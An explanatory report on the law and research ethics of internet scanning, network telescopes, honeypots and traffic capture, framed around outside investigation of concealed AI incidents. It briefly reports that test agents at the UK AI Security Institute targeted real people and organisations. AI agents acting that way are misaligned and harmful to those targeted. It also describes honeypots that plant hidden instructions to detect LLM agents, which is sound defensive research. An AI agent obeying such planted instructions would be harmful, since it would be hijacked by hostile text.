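# Legal and ethical limits on internet measurement and traffic monitoring

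## What do internet observers do, and what kinds of rules apply?

Internet measurement means observing the internet directly to learn how it works and what people and machines do on it. University researchers, security companies, network operators, government agencies and volunteers all do this. Active measurement involves sending data to other machines and recording the replies, while passive measurement involves recording other people's traffic without adding to it. Observers have to consider laws against hacking and eavesdropping, privacy law, the contracts they have signed and the professional norms of their field. No single law covers internet measurement in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom.

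### Addresses, ports, packets and encryption

A machine on the internet sends and receives data using an IP address, a number that works roughly like a postal address. The older version, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to try every one. The newer version, IPv6, has so many that a scanner has to choose its targets. *XMap* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for scanning both. One address can offer many services at once, distinguished by port, a number between 0 and 65,535. By convention, encrypted websites use port 443 and remote logins use port 22.

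Data travels in packets. Each packet has a header, which carries the sender's and recipient's addresses, the ports and some control flags. Most packets also have a payload, which carries the message or a piece of it. Encryption scrambles the payload so that only the two ends can read it. The addresses must stay readable because routers need them to deliver the packet. Somebody who records an encrypted connection can still learn which two addresses were in contact, when, and how much data they exchanged.

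A good deal of law depends on the difference between content (what a communication says) and metadata (who sent it, to whom, when and how much). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the federal Wiretap Act treat "contents" as information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning", and define interception as acquiring contents with a device. The definition of contents also included the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication until Congress removed those words in 1986. Metadata has its own legal category, which grew out of the pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a telephone line. The current wording, which TaoSecurity's *Understanding Legal Issues of Network Monitoring* (2003) quotes, covers "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information".

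On a plain reading, then, a person who keeps only headers intercepts nothing. But *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) warns that inspecting packets may count as interception even if the researcher retains only the addressing information. This warning matters in practice because capture software commonly takes in the whole packet before it discards the payload.

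### Scanning

An internet-wide scan is an active measurement that tries every public address, or a large random share of them. The best-known tool is ZMap, a free program released in 2013. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) recounts its history. ZMap runs from one machine with one command. It steps through the addresses in a scrambled order, sends each a small packet of the kind that opens a connection, and records which ones answer. An ordinary one-gigabit link can carry up to 1.488 million such packets a second, enough to cover all of IPv4 on a single port in about 48 minutes. Scanning one port misses many services, though, because only 3% of unencrypted web services run on port 80, the port assigned to them.

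An answer shows only that a service may be there. To identify the service, the scanner needs a second tool that completes the connection and reads the greeting, or banner, which often gives the software's name and version. The computer's owner may mistake this exchange for an attack. Durumeric and colleagues note that some harmless remote-login handshakes appear in the owner's logs as failed login attempts. Eavesdropping law is rarely a concern, because the scanner collects the machine's own replies and not other people's correspondence.

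Anyone with a server and a tolerant hosting company can scan the internet, and many people do. In the first quarter of 2024, the scanning tool ZMap accounted for 35.4% of the packets in internet-wide IPv4 scans that used TCP, the most common connection protocol. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, and none of the hundred networks that sent the most belonged to a university. Criminals use the tool too. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) reports that 42 servers in 29 countries received 46.8 million scans in twenty days of August 2026, or about 56,000 per server per day.

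Many researchers use scan data collected by others and send no packets themselves. *Expanding Access, Exposing Risk* (2026), a study of computers connected through the Starlink satellite network, used data from Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously. The dataset included each machine's address, network, location and software details. The study selected about 33,000 Starlink hosts and a comparison group of 1.78 million others from one day's data, then matched their software against a public list of known flaws.

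### Waiting for traffic to arrive

A network telescope is a block of unused addresses whose owner records all the traffic that arrives. Since no one has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, the traffic is mostly scans, along with traffic sent by mistake and "backscatter", the replies that victims of flooding attacks send to the telescope because the attacker forged its addresses as the return address. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) recommends the method as ethical because the telescope's owner contacts no one.

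The data that network telescopes collect is nearly all metadata. In *Merit Network Telescope*, Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) processed close to twenty years of recordings from a telescope in the United States that now covers about 500,000 addresses. In recent years the average packet has been around 60 to 70 bytes long, which leaves little room for anything beyond the header. The team extracted each packet's time, protocol, source and destination addresses and ports, and flags.

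Large blocks of idle addresses are scarce and valuable, so until recently few organisations could run a telescope. Cloud computing now makes it possible for more of them. In *Split Skies*, Kempen, Schumann and Holz (2026) rented 28 small machines in 11 countries for twenty days and had each one record what arrived without replying. At 2026 prices the machines would cost about $120. Getting permission to rent them was harder. The team's first choice in China, Alibaba Cloud, flagged the account as suspicious and asked for bank statements, which it judged to show insufficient funds. Tencent, a rival provider, accepted the team. Company terms and identity checks had determined who could observe what before any statute became relevant.

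What an observer sees depends heavily on where its machines are. During the Tencent deployment, one network sent about 481,000 packets to the seven machines in mainland China but only 2,590 to the seven that the team rented from the same company elsewhere in Asia. An observer outside China would have seen almost no sign of that campaign. A break-in aimed at a single company would leave even less trace on a network telescope, probably none.

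A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to record what intruders do to it. Its owner can keep every command an intruder types, so it collects content as well as metadata. Anyone who can run a server can run a honeypot. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) built decoys to catch AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. They planted hidden instructions that a language model would probably follow but a conventional attack script would ignore, and they timed the responses. In about three months they logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents.

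Two years later, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) took the technique further in *Say Shibboleth*. They make the intruder write something, such as a change request, before the decoy hands over fake credentials, and then identify the model from its writing style. In experiments with a known list of 15 candidate models, their system picked the right one about 90% of the time. It does not identify whoever is running the model. The decoy's owner also cannot see the attacker's own machine. Some other designs run code on that machine to see it, but Pasquini and colleagues excluded these as a form of "hack-back", or counter-intrusion. A honeypot of that kind exposes its owner to the same computer-misuse law (the criminal law against unauthorised access to computers or interference with them) that the intruder has broken.

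### Recording traffic in transit

Packet capture on a link means copying every packet that passes a given point, such as a cable, a router or a wireless network. It does not disturb anyone's machine, but it is the most intrusive method here because it records other people's communications, including the content of any unencrypted traffic. The network's operator, such as a university, employer or internet provider, can do it easily. An outsider usually needs the operator's help, although anyone within radio range can capture traffic on unencrypted Wi-Fi.

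Most operators keep less detailed data, called flow records. Each record summarises the metadata of one connection (addresses, ports, times and byte counts) and by design leaves out what was said, much as an itemised phone bill does. Routers can produce flow records automatically, so internet providers and cloud companies hold them in bulk. Outsiders get them only if a holder chooses to share them.

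Logs of name lookups are harder to classify. Before a browser can open a website, it has to send a query to a server called a resolver, which translates the site's name into an address. Whoever runs the resolver can log the name requested, the address the query came from, and the time. The log is metadata about the visit that follows, but the lookup is also a communication, and the name is its content. The resolver's operator receives these queries in the ordinary course of business, whereas someone who copies them in transit is in the same position as a person capturing packets.

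Each method runs into some rules sooner than others:

| Method | Rules it chiefly meets | What brings them in |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scan | Computer misuse; ethics review | Packets reach machines whose owners never agreed to it |
| Network telescope | Contract; data protection | The observer often rents the addresses, and keeps those of the senders |
| Honeypot | Ethics review; computer misuse if the decoy strikes back | The owner deceives intruders and records what they do |
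| Packet capture on a link | Wiretapping | The recording can hold other people's content |
| Flow records | Data protection | The records tie addresses, and perhaps people, to times and contacts |
| Name-lookup logs | Data protection; wiretapping if a third party copies the lookups in transit | The names show which sites somebody meant to visit |

Data protection here means the European and British rules on personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The pairings between methods and kinds of rules are loose. For example, contracts can restrict any method that runs on rented machines.

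### Three kinds of limit

Some conduct is criminal. The government brings the case, and a conviction can lead to a fine, prison and a criminal record. Unlawful interception in the United States carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have wide discretion, as Park and Albert point out, and may decline to bring a case even when they believe somebody has committed a crime.

Other conduct, such as breach of contract, is unlawful without being a crime. A private party can sue for money or for an order to stop, and in Europe a data-protection regulator can also act. Park and Albert think companies seldom sue over breaches of their terms of service, because the damages would be small and the publicity bad; they are more likely to close the offender's account. The same act can be both a crime and a civil wrong. Under the main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,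 the government can prosecute unauthorised access, and anyone who has suffered at least $5,000 of harm from it can sue.

The law permits some conduct that colleagues condemn. A researcher who scans the whole internet at full speed, without saying who is scanning or offering a way to opt out, may break no law but still draw complaints, get blocked and have a paper rejected. The norms come partly from general statements such as the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research, and partly from practitioners. Durumeric and colleagues advise scanning no more than the research needs, publishing a contact address, honouring requests for exclusion and trying new code on one's own systems first. They resist making these fixed rules, noting that someone tracking a particular attacker may do better to scan without attribution.

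Peer approval doesn't show that a measurement is legal. Sicker, Ohm and Grunwald (2007) began *Legal issues surrounding monitoring during network research* after the law professor among them, a former computer-crime prosecutor, told the two computer scientists that measurements they were planning might violate federal law. Conversely, according to Park and Albert, universities and other employers often avoid research that is common practice and probably legal. National borders add to the uncertainty, since an internet-wide scan reaches machines under nearly every country's law within an hour.

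### Why the observer's position matters

A concealed AI incident is a serious event that an AI system caused and that those responsible have not disclosed. Outside observation matters because the company or government agency involved holds the best records and also decides whether anyone hears of them. In July 2026, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began targeting real people and organisations, and the institute's own security staff noticed odd data leaving its network, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute published its findings, but another owner might not have. An AI system that acts on the internet leaves traces on other people's machines, and an independent observer might detect some of them. An independent observer here means a person or body outside both the government and the company, with no legal power to demand data. *Ethical and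 Legal Dilemmas of Digital Accountability Research* describes outside investigators of states and companies as facing far more powerful parties, often without institutional guidelines. The law adds to these difficulties because most of its permissions depend on whether the observer owns the network, is a party to the traffic, or is neither.

American wiretap law is the clearest example. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) bans interception in general, then lists exceptions. A communications provider may intercept traffic in the normal course of business when necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. A party to a communication may record it, and so may anyone with one party's consent, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Anyone may receive communications that a system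 makes readily accessible to the general public. None of the federal monitoring laws that Sicker and colleagues examined has an exception for scientific research. So a network's operator and a packet's recipient might both lawfully hold copies of the packet, while an outsider who tapped the cable to get the same copy would have committed a felony, even if the aim was to serve the public. Scans, telescopes and honeypots suit outsiders partly because they make the observer the sender or recipient of the traffic.

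## What do research ethics norms ask of people who scan and measure the internet?

Most people whose machines answer a scan never agreed to take part in research and never hear about it. Medical researchers protect their subjects mainly by asking for consent, but internet researchers cannot ask millions of strangers. They rely instead on the general principles of the Menlo Report and on practical customs that developed around scanning tools. Neither is legally binding, and both depend heavily on researchers to police themselves.

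### From Belmont to Menlo

American research ethics is based on the Belmont Report (1979), which a national commission wrote after a series of medical scandals. In the best-known case, doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis to watch the disease develop. The Belmont Report has three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing it against the likely benefit. Justice means being fair in choosing subjects and in sharing the burdens and benefits of research. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule put these principles into practice, chiefly by requiring a committee called an institutional review board to oversee federally funded research on human subjects.

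*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the three Belmont principles to research on computers and networks and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, and most of the fifteen participants were computer scientists or lawyers.

The Menlo group also widened the range of people a researcher has to consider. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. A researcher who sends a packet to a router can plausibly say that the study has no human subjects. The Menlo group proposed asking whether the research could harm people, whether or not they are its subjects, since a crashed router cuts off everyone who depends on it. Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, quote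 a participant who told colleagues who said they worked only with bytes that a medical researcher might as well claim to work only with blood samples.

A companion volume, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), explains why safeguards from medical research suit network research poorly. A drug trial typically involves hundreds or thousands of people whom the researchers meet, and it runs slowly enough for someone to stop it when patients fall ill. A network experiment can affect millions of machines within seconds, and the researcher usually can't tell who uses them. The volume suggests that the riskiest computing research may eventually need something like the specialist committees that oversee work on dangerous viruses. Those committees include more experts in the field than an ordinary review board and check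 on projects more often.

### The four principles applied to one scan

Suppose a researcher sends one packet to port 443 at every IPv4 address to count the encrypted websites on the public internet.

Respect for persons would normally require informed consent. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), who introduced the scanning tool in *ZMap*, concluded that nobody could ask the owners of all the scanned machines in advance, and that a machine has no standard way to signal that it is off limits, as a website can with a file for search engines. Under the Common Rule, which *The Menlo Report* follows here, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Subjects should also receive further information afterwards where appropriate. Sending a single connection packet probably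 meets these conditions if the researchers publish an explanation that puzzled owners can find.

Scanners also let owners opt out, which partly takes the place of consent. It is a weak substitute because a full-speed scan finishes within an hour. Most owners who object will do so after that, so opting out will protect them only from later scans.

Beneficence requires researchers to estimate harm, and the load on other people's networks is easy to estimate. ZMap scans addresses in random order, so no network receives a burst. At full gigabit speed, a network of 256 addresses gets one 40-byte packet about every 10.6 seconds, and a network of 65,536 addresses gets about 1,000 bytes a second. Neither rate will strain healthy equipment.

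The results of a scan can do far more damage than its packets. In February 2013 the ZMap team scanned for newly announced flaws in UPnP, a protocol that home devices use to find one another. They found 3.4 million vulnerable devices in under two hours, and noted that an attacker could have infected them all in about the same time. Another of their scans located between 79% and 86% of the "bridges" then in use for Tor, an anonymity network. Bridges are relays that Tor's operators keep off public lists so that censors cannot block them. A researcher who published a list of bridges could expose people who rely on staying hidden, even though the scan sent each bridge only a few harmless packets.

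A scan of every address satisfies the principle of justice in one respect, because it singles nobody out. *The Menlo Report* says researchers should not target a population for convenience, which would rule out scanning one country because its network operators complain less. But a scan that treats every address alike still burdens some owners more than others. Of the 145 recipients who wrote to the ZMap team about its scans, 41 were small or medium businesses and 38 were home users. Few of these businesses and home users are likely to employ anyone who can tell a research scan from an attack.

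Under the principle of respect for law and public interest, researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, comply with them, be open about their methods, and be accountable for the results. Complete compliance may be impossible when nearly every country's laws apply. Where laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, the Menlo group wrote, researchers should have an "ethically defensible justification" and be ready to accept the consequences. This comes close to endorsing civil disobedience, but it gives no legal protection to researchers who break the law. A review board's approval doesn't protect them either, because the board may waive consent for ethical purposes while a privacy or trespass statute still requires it.

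### How the Menlo Report was made, and what force it has

Finn and Shilton interviewed eleven of the fifteen participants in 2018. The project had begun in 2009 as a series of workshops attached to meetings of PREDICT, a Homeland Security programme that helped companies share network data with researchers. People already in that circle could easily attend, and few others did. One participant remembered about 50 people at the early workshops, 40 of them computer scientists. Few ethicists and no social scientists or representatives of the public took part. Researchers whose past work had caused controversy were also absent, and some participants thought this had let the group avoid its hardest questions.

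Finn and Shilton call the result "bricolage" because the group built it from whatever was available, including Belmont. They read the fourth principle as a compromise between participants who wanted researchers to treat network data as data about people, with review boards in charge, and others who thought that existing law was enough and that more review would only create bureaucracy. The compromise left open what a researcher should do when the law and the public interest conflict. Somebody investigating a concealed AI incident may well face that choice, and the Menlo Report provides no procedure for making it.

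The Menlo Report has no enforcement mechanism. The US Department of Homeland Security published it for comment in the Federal Register in December 2011, received sixteen comments, and never completed the process of turning its principles into a rule. A university researcher with a federal grant must still satisfy the Common Rule where it applies. A volunteer or a company's security team usually has no review board to satisfy, although the Menlo group also addressed its guidance to independent and corporate researchers.

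The principles get most of their practical force from academic conferences, because computer scientists need conference papers to advance. The Internet Measurement Conference told authors to consider ethical standards as early as 2009, when two members of the Menlo group sat on its programme committee. The USENIX Security conference added an ethics requirement in 2013, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy did so in 2017. By 2019 the Internet Measurement Conference was referring authors to the Menlo Report. Finn and Shilton find it hard to say how much of this the report caused. Conference requirements affect only people who want to publish papers, and most scanning today is commercial.

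### Carna and Encore

Two studies from the years around the Menlo Report show which questions its principles can and can't settle. In 2012 an anonymous person or group carried out a census of the internet using other people's equipment. Their program tried default passwords on devices that accepted remote logins over telnet, an old unencrypted protocol. Where a password worked, the program installed a scanner, which then looked for more such devices. The resulting network of hijacked machines, called the Carna botnet, grew to about 420,000 devices. Over three months it surveyed IPv4 on more than 600 TCP ports and 100 ports of the simpler UDP protocol, and its makers claimed they could cover a single port in about an hour. They then published the results.

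The makers of the census also defended their conduct, pointing out that their program ran at low priority to avoid slowing the device, left a note with a contact address, and disappeared when the owner restarted the device. Legitimate scanners offer similar courtesies, but the central objection remains that the makers logged into computers without permission. Durumeric and colleagues called the census illegal and observed that ZMap could match its speed without "stolen resources".

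The comparison with ZMap is a little unfair because ZMap did not exist in 2012, but researchers already had lawful alternatives. In 2011 another team scanned one port across all of IPv4 in 25 hours, using 25 rented Amazon servers, for about $300. At that price, covering 700 ports would have cost about $210,000. Breaking into 420,000 devices saved time and money on a survey that a well-funded group could have carried out lawfully, and those savings are a poor justification for the break-ins.

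Encore, which Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster published in 2015, is a harder case. They wanted to learn which websites governments were blocking without recruiting volunteers in each country, so they asked website owners to add a short piece of code to their pages. When somebody visited such a page, the code made the visitor's browser fetch a small item, such as an icon, from a site that a censor might be blocking, and report whether it had arrived. Visitors saw nothing and were not asked for consent. The paper analysed 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries.

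A government might notice the request and blame the visitor. Burnett and Feamster replied that ordinary web pages constantly make browsers contact other sites without asking permission. They eventually limited their tests to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which many pages already made browsers contact. They also argued that asking for consent could make visitors less safe, because a person who had agreed to the test could no longer claim ignorance.

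The review boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton declined to review the project because they did not consider it human-subjects research. The programme committee of SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the paper but printed a statement on its first page. The committee said that it valued the technical work but found the experiments ethically controversial, and that it did not endorse the technique or its use. It would have rejected the paper without reading it if the researchers had not consulted their boards. It also said that future guidelines should forbid experiments that expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent.

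*Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (Amin, Athar and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a researcher who cited what appears to be the Encore study as an example of how review boards fail. The researcher said the board had looked for the kinds of harm that psychology research can cause and had missed the possibility that some visitors lived in countries that severely punish people for visiting certain sites. The Menlo group had already asked researchers to respect people who are affected by a study without being its targets. Applying that principle to Encore requires judging how a particular censor would behave, which neither the researchers nor the boards were well placed to do.

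### What scanners have agreed to do

Ordinary scanning carries less risk than Encore, so the customary precautions are modest. The ZMap team followed its own advice in about 200 internet-wide scans over a year. It put a web page on each scanning machine explaining the research, and gave the machines names that identified them as part of a university project. It spread its largest surveys over 12 hours and 64 source addresses to avoid setting off alarms. On request, the team excluded 91 organisations and individuals, which together held about 3.75 million addresses, or 0.11% of all public addresses. Two internet providers accounted for nearly half of those. Of the 145 correspondents who contacted the team, 15 threatened legal action or a flooding attack, and flooding traffic arrived in two cases.

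Eleven years later Durumeric and colleagues judged the original recommendations still sound but revised them:

| Subject | 2013 advice | 2024 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Scan no more than the research requires | The same, after checking whether existing data would do |
| Speed | Spread traffic over time or over several source addresses | Use the lowest rate that serves the research |
| Identity | Explain the scan on a web page and in the machine's domain name | The same "when possible", with contact details in the public register of address holders |
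| Opt-out | Make it simple and honour it promptly | Make it simple, and publish the scanner's addresses so that operators can block them |
| Testing | Make sure the scan will not overwhelm the local network | Also try new code on one's own systems, then start small |
| Results | No advice | Publish the data, report security flaws and consider warning owners |

The team now also checks that each opt-out request comes from the network's owner, and lets exclusions expire after one or two years because addresses change hands. Most owners do not ask again after their exclusion expires. The team also doubts that institutions should share their exclusion lists, since the addresses on them may have new owners.

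One change, however, made ZMap less open. The tool used to write the number 54321 into a field of every packet, so that anyone could recognise it, but since early 2024 it has filled that field with random numbers by default. The team tested both settings in April 2024, on samples covering 10% of IPv4, and found no significant difference in how many machines answered, which suggests that hardly anyone had been using the number to block scans. Outsiders had been able to use the number to measure how much scanning was done with ZMap, which will now be harder.

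In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, described a more deliberate form of labelling in an advisory document, RFC 9511. A scanner can place a short text file at a fixed location on a web server at the scanning address, or put a link or contact address inside the packet. Whoever receives the packet can then learn its purpose and whom to contact. But nothing authenticates the label, so a criminal can claim to be a university or give somebody else's contact details.

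*Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, Knodel and Grover, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to write the norms down. It comes from a privacy group in the Internet Research Task Force, which does longer-term research, and sets out what researchers should consider before measuring anything that involves other people's traffic. The document is a draft with no standing as a standard. Version 14, dated 25 January 2026, was due to expire on 29 July 2026, because such drafts lapse after six months unless a new version replaces them. The draft is unfinished, and its passage on anonymisation still contains a note to add references. It also recommends ZMap's IP ID value of 54321 as an example of transparency, two years after ZMap dropped that value as the default.

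Its most useful part distinguishes three kinds of consent:

- **Informed consent** comes from the people at risk, after the researcher has explained the risks. Learmonth and colleagues consider it essential where volunteers' phones will try to open censored sites, and even then they urge researchers to look for another design.
- **Proxy consent** comes from someone who can speak for the users, such as an employer or network operator. An employer might allow researchers to record technical settings on the office Wi-Fi, although terms of service that cover engineering work may not cover academic research.
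- **Implied consent** is a presumption that people would not object. The operator of a popular public website can expect surveys of which encryption versions the site supports, but would not expect a flood of simultaneous connections.

To test for implied consent, a researcher should imagine how the people affected would respond if asked. Learmonth and colleagues add that implied consent is not enough for any experiment that may collect sensitive or personally identifying information. That restriction could cover more than they seem to intend, because nearly every scan records IP addresses, which they say can be used to track behaviour and which European law often treats as personal data. On a strict reading, few internet-wide scans could rely on implied consent, which is the only basis they have.

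Proxy consent is of little use to an outside investigator. If a company is concealing an incident, the people with authority to consent for its network are the ones concealing it.

### Whether the customs work

University scanners tend to follow the customs. On its *Opt-Out Page*, Georgia Tech says that its machine regularly scans the entire internet, gives an email address for exclusions and promises an immediate response. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) examined scanners in general, using traffic that arrived at a large network telescope, and identified 46 scanning organisations. Nearly 70% of the scanners that seemed to be conducting surveys did not reveal who they were. Of those that could be identified, about half had no effective opt-out. These figures suggest that a network operator could reliably opt out of only about 15% of survey scanners.

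Only seven scanners checked that an opt-out request came from the network's real administrator. The others would presumably exclude a network without checking who asked, which is convenient for honest owners but lets anyone remove somebody else's network from a survey.

Amin and colleagues show how researchers see the same customs. They interviewed 16 of the 26 members of one measurement group in the European Union, from master's students to senior researchers. All 16 volunteered, so the group's most careful members may be over-represented. Even so, they described several accidents. One team scanned a million addresses, not knowing that a single misconfigured router was answering for a vast number of them. The scan overwhelmed the router, and nobody could connect to it. In another case, a doctoral student's first active measurement disconnected the student's own institute from the internet.

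Outsiders may have suffered more such accidents than anyone knows. One interviewee said the hardest part is finding out whether something has gone wrong. An administrator whose mail server stops responding will often just restart it, perhaps several times, without suspecting a scan. The ZMap team's 145 responses came only from people who noticed the scan, traced it and took the trouble to write. An owner with a broken device and no technical staff would probably have done none of these things.

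The interviewees had little faith in formal review. Many boards come from medicine, and one researcher summed up their approach as asking whether anyone would die. Another had never seen a board take a strong stand on ethics. The interviewees had little more faith in conference rules. The second researcher called the ethics sections in papers "kind of a fig leaf" that lets researchers say they did their duty if something goes wrong. These sections also come too late, because reviewers read them after the experiment is over. Most of the group learned what was acceptable from supervisors, colleagues and earlier papers. They said this taught them practical habits, such as never starting a scan at the weekend, when nobody will answer if something breaks. One also saw a risk that students would simply absorb their supervisor's opinions.

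The fig-leaf complaint is fair but incomplete, because the interviews also describe researchers who held back when no rule required it. The team that overwhelmed the router stopped its experiment. Another researcher, who had set up a vulnerable machine to study attackers, found that a botnet was routing innocent people's data through it and threw the data away, although it would have been interesting to study.

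### When the target would refuse

All these norms assume that the owner of a scanned machine is a bystander who deserves courtesy, but sometimes the owner is the subject of the investigation and has something to hide. A network operator who recognises a scanner can block it or feed it false answers, and if the scanner offers an opt-out, the operator can easily use it to end the inquiry.

Recent guidance allows researchers to leave some scans unattributed. Learmonth and colleagues accept unlabelled probes if a label would defeat the study's purpose, as it might when a censor treats known researchers differently from everyone else. They also recommend considering the context of an opt-out request, in case a censor is using it to hide that a site is unreachable. Durumeric and colleagues, who also accept some unattributed scans, add that excluding certain networks could invalidate a study. A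 company concealing an AI incident would have similar reasons to identify and block an investigator's scanner.

For a general survey, though, hiding gains very little. Even in the worst cases that Durumeric and colleagues cite, such as the well-known scanners run by the company Censys, blocking causes scanners to miss less than 5% of services. That loss matters little when counting how many servers run a certain program, but it is a bigger concern for somebody investigating a single company, which could easily be among the few that block.

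Covert scanning burdens security staff, who must decide with little information whether to investigate each unexplained probe. The SANS Internet Storm Center publishes a list of research scanners to help defenders read their logs, but admits that it mostly takes scanners' word that they mean no harm. The list works only as long as honest scanners identify themselves. Nearly 70% of survey scanners are already anonymous, and each researcher who joins them, even for a good reason, makes the rest harder to tell from criminals. If a covert scan breaks something, the owner has nobody to call, whereas a complaint could have reached the team that overwhelmed the router.

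Under the draft's exception, the researcher alone judges whether a label would spoil the study. The makers of Carna evidently thought their own project was harmless. One of Amin's interviewees thought that someone other than the researcher should weigh risks and benefits, because people who care about a topic are biased in its favour.

These objections rule out covert scans of the whole internet, which would burden millions of uninvolved owners in order to deceive one. They have less force against a slow, unlabelled scan of the public addresses of one organisation that the researcher has specific grounds to suspect. Even then, the researcher needs to stay anonymous only to the target. *The Menlo Report* provides a precedent in studies of criminal activity, which often need deception and for which review boards may waive both consent and later notification. A board or another trusted body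 could record the researcher's identity and reasons beforehand, and the researcher could publish them afterwards.

One episode from the interviews shows why such a record is useful. A scan of the whole address space happened to hit a server that criminals were using to control hijacked machines and that police were watching. The researcher's university received questions, but the researcher had told the institute about the scan in advance, and the matter was soon settled. An observer with no institution would have to arrange something similar before starting, perhaps with a lawyer or an established research group.

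Investigators may be able to avoid the problem by checking existing data before scanning, as both Durumeric and colleagues and the Storm Center advise. Looking up a company's machines in a commercial dataset doesn't alert anyone. This doesn't work if the company has opted out of the commercial scans too, or if the investigator needs something those scans do not look for.

Refusing an opt-out request is harder to defend than scanning anonymously. Scanners offer opt-outs because they cannot ask for consent, and implied consent is only a guess about what the owner would say. An objection from the owner replaces that guess with an answer. For software updates that double as experiments, Learmonth and colleagues likewise want an explicit refusal to override any presumed consent. A researcher who keeps scanning after an objection has to justify the scan entirely by its value to the public, and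 should be able to explain why no other source would do. The objection may also matter in court, since computer-misuse law depends largely on whether access was authorised.

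## When is scanning someone else's computer a crime?

The main American, British and German computer-misuse laws do not mention scanning, so a prosecutor has to show that a scan amounted to unauthorised access or to interference with a machine. In the UK, access is unauthorised if the owner did not consent and the scanner knew it. In Germany, the scanner must also have got past some protection, such as a password. Probing a machine that somebody left open by mistake could therefore be a crime in the UK but lawful in Germany. American courts have moved towards the German approach since 2021 without fully adopting it.

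### What the offences require

The American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Its broadest offence, as set out in govinfo's official text, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, is to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or exceed authorised access, and so obtain information from a "protected computer". That term covers any machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which includes almost everything on the internet. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

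Other parts of the Act deal with damage, meaning any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The most serious offence requires intent to cause damage, so someone who accidentally crashes a router while scanning it does not commit it. But someone who intentionally accesses a machine without authorisation and causes damage and financial loss commits a lesser offence, even if the damage was accidental. Much therefore depends on the meaning of "without authorization", which Congress never defined.

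Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is wider. A person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The machine need not have been protected, and the access need not succeed, because the offence is complete once the person makes any computer, even their own, do something with that intent. Access includes copying data, displaying it, and causing a program to run. It is unauthorised if the person neither controls such access nor has consent from someone who does. The maximum sentence is two years. A separate offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers knowingly unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so.

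Read literally, section 1 covers nearly everything people do online, since nobody asks permission before loading a website. Courts avoid this result by finding implied consent. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court accepted that anyone who runs a machine to receive email ordinarily consents to receiving it, but held that this consent did not cover a flood of emails meant to disrupt the system. The limits of implied consent to scanning are much less clear.

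One conviction shows that a person can commit the British offence without getting past any protection. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated through a tsunami appeal's website, then worried that the site was fake. He added a few characters to the web address to see whether he could reach files outside the site's public folder. He couldn't, but the request set off an alarm, and in 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted him under section 1 and fined him £400.

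Cuthbert would probably have fared better under German law. Section 202a of the criminal code punishes anyone who, without authority, overcomes special security to gain access to data not meant for them. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. The offender need not read or copy anything, because being able to see the data is enough, as Germany's justice ministry explains in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024). Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) criticise the law for disregarding motive in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German computer scientists' association.

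The security does not have to be good. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2020) held that data count as specially secured if precautions exclude access or make it appreciably harder. In 2021 the researcher Lilith Wittmann found that a campaign app belonging to the CDU, a major political party, exposed tens of thousands of records. Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, recalls that Wittmann faced a criminal complaint despite giving the party time to fix the flaw before it became public. Prosecutors dropped the case because the app had not protected the data. In another case that began in 2021, an IT contractor found a password in software from a company called Modern Solution and used it to open a database of other people's customer records. The password counted as protection even though it was easy to find. A court in Jülich fined the contractor €3,000 in January 2024, and a higher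 court upheld the conviction that November.

Section 202b covers interception, and section 202c covers preparing either offence, for instance by making or obtaining passwords or programs to commit it. Section 202c alarmed security researchers when it became law in 2007, because many of their tools are also useful to criminals. The Federal Constitutional Court eased some of those fears in 2009 by ruling that a program's "purpose" is what the person intends to do with it, not what it could be used for. A researcher who downloads ZMap to count web servers is therefore not preparing a crime. The British equivalent is a little broader because it also covers someone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to assist an offence.

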